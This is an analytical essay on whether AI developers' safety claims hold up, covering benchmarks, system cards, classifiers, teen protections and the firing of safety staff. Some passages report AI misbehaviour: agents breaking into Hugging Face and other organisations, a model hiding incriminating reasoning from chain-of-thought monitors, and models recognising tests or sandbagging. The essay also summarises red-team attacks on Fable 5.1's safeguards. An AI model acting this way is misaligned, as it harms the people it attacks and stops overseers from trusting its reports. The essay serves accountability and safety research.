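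When scores on a safety benchmark correlate with general ability, a newer model's higher score doesn't prove that safety work succeeded. The developer would have to show that the model scores better than others of similar ability. A low correlation doesn't prove much by itself either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. Epoch AI's later finding that biology scores rose rapidly fits the strong link between capability and knowledge of weapons. But Epoch AI also thinks many WMDP questions are more like a science quiz than the practical work of making a weapon. Ren and colleagues had considered this kind of benchmark fairly safe from safetywashing, because a company cannot improve its safety score by training a larger model. If Epoch AI is right, a company might still improve the score by making a model forget quiz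 facts, even though the model keeps most of its practical use to an attacker.

The evidence on refusing harmful requests is mixed. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and resists jailbreaks better, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI attributes the better resistance to new training methods. OpenAI generated half of the attacks in its fixed jailbreak tests with a model that it had not used to generate the training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. But Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's tests of AI agents on security tasks. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. A new calculation across the models of 2026 would be more informative than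 either example.

### The review by AI Lab Watch

Companies also use tests of dangerous abilities to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published on such tests. He argued that the companies usually failed to explain why their results showed that a model was safe. The results often seemed to show strong abilities.

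OpenAI's report on its model o3 said that the company's models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that they could not do so yet. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, OpenAI published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI considered the first close to saturation, meaning that scores had little room left to rise, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it had concluded that o3 could not yet help novices in this way, or what result would have changed that conclusion. It may have had a good reason, since answering questions about an experiment is easier than guiding a beginner through it.

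In the other example, Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. According to the review, Anthropic failed to draw out the model's full ability on at least one test, and probably on more. A poor score may therefore show only that the company set up the test badly.

Stein-Perlman wrote that it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. He thought that better testing and real accountability would take more resources. A reader who replied to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why companies would do any of this. The reader wrote that failing companies report only what benefits them until they collapse, unless somebody leaks. That is too cynical as a general rule, since OpenAI published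 the o3 scores that made its conclusion look doubtful. But it helps explain why a company might avoid saying in advance which result would stop a release.

In its guidance of May 2026, OpenAI describes avoidable failures to draw out a model's ability as "a measurement failure". OpenAI thus concedes much of the review's point about measurement, although the guidance was not a reply to the review.

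*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found similar gaps when it compared companies' reports with STREAM, a list of 23 things that a report on a chemical or biological test should disclose. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. But 16 of the 23 criteria were each met at least partly by at least one company, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another's best practices.

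*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment in model cards and benchmark reports, and judged 38.1% of them well supported, but only 26.3% of those about safety. Most of these documents were model cards from Hugging Face, so the percentages may not hold for the much longer reports from frontier developers.

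### Which claim does the test support?

In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim their test can support: what a model can do when the tester tries hard to draw out its ability, how well a safeguard holds up against an attack, or how several models compare under the same conditions. Each kind needs a different setup. For example, a harness tuned to one model can help find the limits of that model's ability, but would make a comparison with other models unfair. OpenAI also asks evaluators to explain how they checked for problems such as reward hacking and refusals.

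OpenAI has a commercial interest in some of this advice, since it asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding product. But this request is reasonable because many customers will use the models through Codex. Although OpenAI wrote the guidance for outsiders, readers can apply the same standard to developers' claims about their own models.

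Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 addresses automated AI research, which could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Anthropic says it looked for "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its own development work and did not find one in its internal data. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

The claim depends on the words "sustained" and "AI-attributable" as well as on a number. Suppose Anthropic found that its models were improving 2.2 times as fast as before (the numbers here are invented). If it thought that extra staff and chips had made progress 1.3 times as fast, AI would account for a factor of 2.2 / 1.3, or about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If staff and chips accounted for a factor of only 1.05, AI would account for about 2.1, which is above it. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would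 have progressed without AI, so any estimate will involve a good deal of judgement.

METR (2026), one of the external testers, had access to the model for 10 business days under an unpaid agreement and gave it five tasks. It wanted to assess whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, a question close to the one in the system card. But METR says that it did not set out to verify compliance claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. "Consistent" may be a fair description of the findings, but someone who read only Anthropic's sentence could think that METR had checked the company's internal measurements. The introduction to Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), gives even less context. It mentions testing by external evaluators but does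 not describe their terms.

None of the three kinds of test in OpenAI's guidance would settle this claim. A test of research tasks measures what a model can do in a set time, but the pace of a whole company also depends on how its staff use the model and on what else slows them down.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. As evidence, OpenAI cites a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The system card reports a reduction of about 53%.

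Using the same tasks for both models was a sensible way to compare them. But OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The number of flags could therefore have dropped partly because misbehaviour had become harder to see.

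Suppose, for illustration, that Sol misbehaved seriously in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 90 of them. A 53% reduction would leave Astra with about 42 flags. If the monitor also caught 90% of Astra's serious misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved in about 47 tasks, a real reduction of 53%. If the monitor caught only half, Astra misbehaved in about 85. Astra would have misbehaved as often as Sol if the share the monitor caught had fallen from 90% to about 42%.

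Other results in the system card make that extreme case unlikely. OpenAI also tested both models in simulated workplaces for bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of the tests and Astra in 3.4%. With the instructions that users get by default about when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. Astra probably behaves better than Sol in situations like these, though OpenAI chose and ran the tests.

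OpenAI also says in the system card that the Codex results are mainly evidence about use inside the company and do not directly measure safety for outside users, but the overview omits this. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain that finding no failures in a test does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. It dated the change and described it in a log, which is good practice, but anyone who read only the overview would have missed the caution.

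| | Anthropic's claim about the pace of research | OpenAI's claim about serious flags |
|---|---|---|
| What a reader can check | Whether the wording changes in later cards; METR's terms of access; how the released model does on public research tasks | Whether the overview matches the system card; how the released model behaves on the reader's own coding tasks |
| What needs access | Anthropic's internal measures of its pace | The tasks and flags; whether the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's |
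| What rests on trust | Anthropic's judgement of how much acceleration AI caused, and its willingness to report a doubling | OpenAI's choice of tasks and definition of "serious", and its willingness to publish a worse result |

### Ratings that depend on argument

Some conclusions in system cards summarise a long argument rather than report the result of a single test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had rated the alignment risk of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". By September, after Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations, the card for Opus 5.5 called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Anthropic deserves some credit for raising its risk rating, but outsiders can't tell how much more risk "low" allows than "very low".

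Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument for the newer rating into eight main claims, so readers can identify the step they disagree with. One claim is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. Four narrower claims support it, about earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models and the results of alignment tests. Anthropic describes the problem as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

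Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each piece cuts them in half. Four independent pieces bring them down to 1 to 16, or about 6%. But if all four depend on Anthropic's ability to recognise misalignment when it looks for it, they could share a weakness. In the worst case, the four would count for little more than one piece, leaving the odds at about 1 to 2, or 33%.

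Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, thinks that alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. It thinks tests for covert abilities are weak because models probably recognise them, testers may not draw out the models' full ability, and models could deliberately do badly. Anthropic's first main claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Among the limitations it lists in the same report are that those abilities might be stronger than it believes and that its models might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

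## Products sold or presented as safe

Developers also apply the safety label to products. Meta and OpenAI offer free classifiers, which are models that flag harmful text. Anthropic and others build safeguards into closed models, which customers can use only through the company. Consumer chatbots come with parental controls and software that estimates a user's age. Outsiders can test all of these to some degree, but a fair test has to count both the harmful requests a filter misses and the harmless ones it blocks, because a filter can always reduce the first error by making more of the second.

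### When safety came to rest on safeguards

A developer can argue that its model is safe because the model lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards stop people from using them. Until 2025 the leading developers relied on the first argument. Then, within about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. From then on, the companies' case for calling these models safe depended entirely on the safeguards.

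Filters must stop dangerous requests made through the company's own service, and security must also stop anyone from copying the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without the filters.

Claims about safeguards are also harder to check than claims about a model's abilities. An evaluator can test a finished model for a dangerous ability before release, but a claim that nobody can get dangerous help from a product has to stay true for every customer and after every update. Outsiders can't see whether the company has switched the filters on everywhere.

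The companies' evidence in 2025 was uneven. OpenAI and especially Anthropic outlined their filters and published decent evidence that these resisted attack. Google DeepMind didn't even specify in its report that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers. xAI said it had "deployed filters" against biological and chemical weapons abuse, but didn't say what they were or how well they worked. It also claimed that even without filters its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% under a jailbreak. That claim is hard to reconcile with the model's failure to refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent. Perhaps xAI meant to block only a narrow set of more dangerous requests, in which case it should have described the set.

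On security, Anthropic said it was "highly protected" against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. If that was true, it was probably enough for the models of 2025. But in May 2025 Anthropic added an exemption for insiders, which covers people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. That probably includes many employees, and an outsider who hacked one of them might get the same access. Anthropic may therefore be less well protected against criminals than it said. xAI gave no evidence for its very implausible claim that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

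### One model with two levels of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted customers. It called them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

When someone asks Fable 5.1 for help with hacking, a probe reads the model's internal activity and flags anything related to hacking. A separate classifier then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic used the same kind of fallback for Fable 5 in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

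The safeguards make a large difference. With them off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts against a version of Firefox with known flaws. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, is no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. A claim that Fable 5.1 is safe is therefore mostly a claim about its filters, the vetting of Mythos customers and the security of the weights.

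Even standing instructions can change the result, without any change to the model. Anthropic tested the model without its production filters on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no standing instructions, the model gave a harmful response to 5.3% of the requests. On Anthropic's own chat site, whose instructions include safety guidance, the figure was 0.5%. Anthropic says it graded strictly, so some of these responses were mild.

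On a matching set of harmless requests, the model refused none when it had no instructions and 0.34% on the chat site. These figures leave out the production filters, which Anthropic says will keep blocking some harmless work. A security engineer who reads that the model rarely refuses harmless requests could therefore still find that Fable 5.1 often blocks hers.

Three outside organisations attacked Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards before release:

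- **Trajectory Labs** spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaches, and in four of those sessions the testers did end up with a working exploit after also using a weaker model.
- **10a Labs** ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could turn into a weapon.
- **Gray Swan** used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. It got useful information on none of the harmful questions and two of the others.

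These are good results, but the attacker's failure on all 100 harmful questions doesn't establish that the safeguards never fail. An attacker with a 3% chance of success on each question would still fail on all 100 about 5% of the time. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce results like those in Trajectory Labs' four sessions without Fable 5.1's help, but it reports no test of this.

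Anthropic contracted Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs and published all three sets of results in its own system card. Its summary does not show how often the testers found harmless work blocked. Customers can measure that on their own tasks, but they need Anthropic's permission to compare Fable 5.1 with the less restricted version.

### Classifiers that anyone can download

Researchers can test an open classifier on any text and publish what they find without needing permission. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 predicts whether material falls into hazard categories based on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Meta presents it as one protection among several. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy that the user supplies.

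*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. Four AI models' responses to the prompts produced 5,000 complete sets of prompt, written reasoning and final answer. Three other AI models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people stepped in only when none of the three could point to a passage that supported the label.

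The researchers scored each classifier with F1, which combines precision, the share of its warnings that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe material that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here are some of the scores. The model that Wu and colleagues list as GPTSafeGuard appears to be the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

| Classifier | Prompts | Written reasoning | Final answers |
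|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 48.4% | 52.9% | 51.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| GPTSafeGuard (20B) | 87.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

Llama Guard 4's result is worse than it looks, because a program that flagged every answer would have almost the same F1. About 45% of the final answers were unsafe, so that program would have a precision of 45%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 62%. It would be useless because it would block every harmless answer, but F1 doesn't count harmless answers that are correctly let through. Llama Guard 4 may also draw the line between safe and unsafe differently from the models that did the labelling, which would lower its score without making it a bad product.

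F1 also doesn't show which mistakes a classifier makes. A classifier that scores 62.9% could have raised no false alarms but missed 54% of the unsafe answers, or it could have caught all the unsafe answers but also flagged nearly all the safe ones.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports both how many harmful medical queries a filter missed and how many harmless ones it blocked. The small version of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of the harmful queries. Llama Guard 3 also blocked 64 of the harmless clinical queries, or 6.4%, while ShieldGemma blocked only 1.3%.

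Both classifiers scored below 50% on the prompts in TRACE. Many of those prompts use attack techniques meant to get past safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference from the scores on the medical queries. A company that advertised a 98% detection rate would be telling the truth about the medical queries, but it would badly mislead customers who expected the same protection against determined attackers.

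Llama Guard 3's false alarm rate of 6.4% also matters more in use than in a test. In an invented example, a medical service receives 10,000 questions a day, 10 of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 would probably block all 10, along with about 640 harmless questions. ShieldGemma would block about 130 harmless ones. With either filter, nearly all the blocked questions would be harmless.

Even when a filter is right to block a question, it also prevents the chatbot from giving a useful reply, such as explaining why a dose is dangerous and suggesting a call to a doctor. After the researchers put Llama Guard 3 in front of one chatbot, a measure of the quality of its refusals fell from 96.2% to 1.3%.

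### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising "stronger built-in safety protections". The product is a set of filters, instructions and settings that ChatGPT applies to accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and violence.

Anyone can open an account and try these features, but only OpenAI can see how they perform across all its users. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by Torney and Radesky on the day of the announcement, lists the missing information: how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age, how long alerts take, how often the system fails to send one, and how many families have linked their accounts.

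Torney and Radesky wrote for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The institute had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, and it repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts called for a hotline, a professional or some other medical resource. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) gives these results for accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

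| What ChatGPT's response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The new version missed 26% of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted. It also offered a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one.

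The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is harder to dismiss as chance, but the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be the cause. The institute also didn't measure how often its scorers agreed. Some protections worked well. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, and the reviewers judged much of its mental health advice clinically sound.

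OpenAI told Fried for *Not safe for kids* (2026) that its larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. That doesn't contradict the institute's result, because the number would also rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them were in distress. To show whether its data contradict the result, OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared.

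The most serious dispute is over alerts to parents. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and held conversations of up to an hour explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI has people review flagged material before it alerts anyone and aims to do this within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Engadget also reports that the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute, which makes it less likely that the institute set out to embarrass the company.

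OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. It told Marketplace, for *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before then. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft, so parents could hardly have known about it earlier. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

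That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only four alerts arrived during all the testing, all to accounts that testers had used for weeks. Either the age of the link or the history of the conversations could explain this. New accounts linked for more than three hours could help distinguish between the two explanations, but the institute doesn't say how many there were. If there were even five or six, OpenAI's reply would leave a large part of the result unexplained.

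Sending parents more alerts would not always be better. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting a father like him might endanger a real child. OpenAI has to weigh such cases against those where parents would help, and it could publish how often its reviewers decide against an alert.

The institute and OpenAI also disagree about what OpenAI promised. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but teenagers can easily leave it. The institute counts this as a failure, while OpenAI told Fried that it is intentional. OpenAI's help page says only that chats "start" in this mode, but a parent who sees the setting among the parental controls could reasonably expect the mode to be harder to leave. It is up to regulators and courts to decide whether wording like this legally misleads customers.

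ChatGPT's age estimates have a similar problem. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days as young teenagers would, sometimes stating that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teen version. The test shows that a 13-year-old who claims to be an adult may spend at least a week without the full protections. It was too short to show that the system works worse than OpenAI claims, because OpenAI says that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime.

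TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had also made the opposite error and put some adults in the teen version. They can correct this by sending a selfie to an outside verification company, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, but some objected to the loss of privacy. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then ask more adults for selfies. To judge whether the balance is reasonable, parents and other users would need both error rates, measured on accounts whose owners' ages an outsider had confirmed.

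## What employees can reveal

Employees are often the only people who can compare a company's public claims with what it does, because they read the internal messages and know which precautions managers skipped. Some of OpenAI's staff, for example, can see how often ChatGPT fails to send an alert, which parents can't see.

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) says that the New York Times reported this exchange and that twenty House Democrats cited it in a letter to Altman on 29 October 2026. On 31 August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from one of those Democrats, Greg Casar of Texas,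 without mentioning the warnings.

On the day of the new letter, OpenAI published a result that gives the warnings some support. In a replay of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors raised a flag more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to act. OpenAI presumably designed the monitors with that attack in mind, so they may do worse against an unfamiliar one.

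### What keeps employees quiet

An employee who thinks a public claim is false can rarely prove it without revealing something confidential. Many employees also own shares that would lose value in a scandal, or feel loyal to colleagues and think they can do more good by staying. Those who do speak may be wrong. An engineer might know that managers turned down her team's request for chips but not that another team got them for similar work. She might also be angry about a missed promotion, or have a new job with a competitor.

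Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

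These terms did harm even if OpenAI never enforced them. While the terms applied, an outsider who heard no complaints from former staff couldn't tell whether those staff were content or afraid of losing their shares. In the letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, the senators who asked Altman about compute that July also said the public had to be able to trust OpenAI on matters including its employment practices.

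In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees, eleven of the thirteen from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
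3. It will support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The quotations in the last two come from Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The fourth principle requires the most of a company, since the employee would probably be the one to decide that the other processes had failed.

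Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The criticism was fair, because outsiders had no specific event to investigate. But the signatories said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, so the lack of detail isn't good evidence that they had none to give. An independent organisation of the kind they proposed could have heard the details in private.

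### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's external review. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). She had also helped organise support for slowing down, or "pacing", frontier development.

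Balesni and Korbak had been trying to keep models' chains of thought readable. They worried that new designs would let models reason for longer without writing down the steps. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking developers not to adopt such designs. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

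On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but the company began investigating the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a later Wall Street Journal article, describes what followed. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

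METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs of the attack and has since hired him, so he was not simply an outside campaigner. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for the dismissals | Repeated breaches of its policy on sensitive information | A pretext to punish work on safety | The findings of the investigation |
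| Contact with outside safety groups | The misconduct went beyond it | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave this as the reason | Written permissions and instructions |
| Signal | Not approved, but not the sole reason | Disappearing messages are good security practice | The policy in force at the time |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave repeated access as the reason; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Mail logs and her request to remove the access |
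| Company secrets | The three mishandled sensitive information | They never shared confidential information outside the company | Surviving messages and documents |

Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI fired them for reasons other than the ones it gave them. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking, as he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety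 researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI's statements about the dismissals are not fully consistent. In its first statement, OpenAI cited violations that included work with an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company later told NPR the mishandling went beyond such work. But when it described a "pattern of misconduct" to Forlini, it did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. It may have been avoiding comment on METR itself. Still, the first two statements support Korbak's claim that contact with outsiders was at least part of the reason for the dismissals.

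### How strong is each account?

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate a leak about the design of its best model. If employees discuss sensitive work in disappearing messages, the company can't find out later what they shared. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism. On 10 September, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. Neither lost his job immediately, which is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI fires anyone who talks about danger.

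The company's explanation for dismissing Wang is the hardest to follow. She says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. A spokeswoman then told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. OpenAI may object to something Wang did with the access, but it hasn't said what. Wang says she told nobody else what was in the email.

Two earlier firings also make people suspicious. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't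 tell who was right in either case, so both are weak evidence of what happened in October.

Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information and says he never shares such material with reporters. His denial doesn't settle whether the three researchers gave him any, which would be a different breach. Both sides may also be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule on information while doing useful safety work, and OpenAI may have been less forgiving because it was tired of their arguments. In their letter to OpenAI's leadership, the researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". If the rules were that vague, managers had a lot of freedom to decide whom to punish.

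OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the findings, but a poor one for withholding them from the three researchers. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to them, and it could send each of them the specific allegations and let them decide whether to publish. It could also ask its Safety and Security Committee to have an independent lawyer review the evidence.

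In their letter, the researchers had recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside assessors, keep models monitorable, and protect open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI agreed with all three recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have expressed strong support whether or not it meant it. He thinks employees need signals that are hard to fake showing that speaking up won't damage their careers. By late October OpenAI had announced a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, so it had not cut off METR as the three researchers feared it might.

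A company can work with outside evaluators while its staff are too frightened to be frank with them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These are second-hand reports from people with a grievance. Evaluators could test them by asking current staff in confidence.

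The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire people who share safety information. OpenAI doesn't have to answer, since a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force.

### What a resignation shows

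Employees can also leave in protest, as Leike did in 2024. Giving up a well-paid job suggests that a person is sincere, but they may still be mistaken.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned with a public letter saying that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he described no incident that an outsider could investigate. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. Anyone could confirm that the company had begun testing advertisements, but she mainly predicted that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to exploit what users confide in the chatbot. The former xAI employee's allegation that engineers pushed unreviewed changes into the live product is easier to check than either of these claims,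 because xAI's records would show who approved each change.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

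Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports that he still owned equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's rival. This gives him a possible financial interest, but it hardly explains a post that attacked both companies equally strongly.

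Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He did not accuse the company of faking its safety work, so his charge of irresponsibility was mostly a judgement about whether anyone should build such systems this fast. He also said that models detect when they are being tested, which outsiders can check. Apollo, for example, tested GPT-5.5 and found signs that it often recognised alignment tests.

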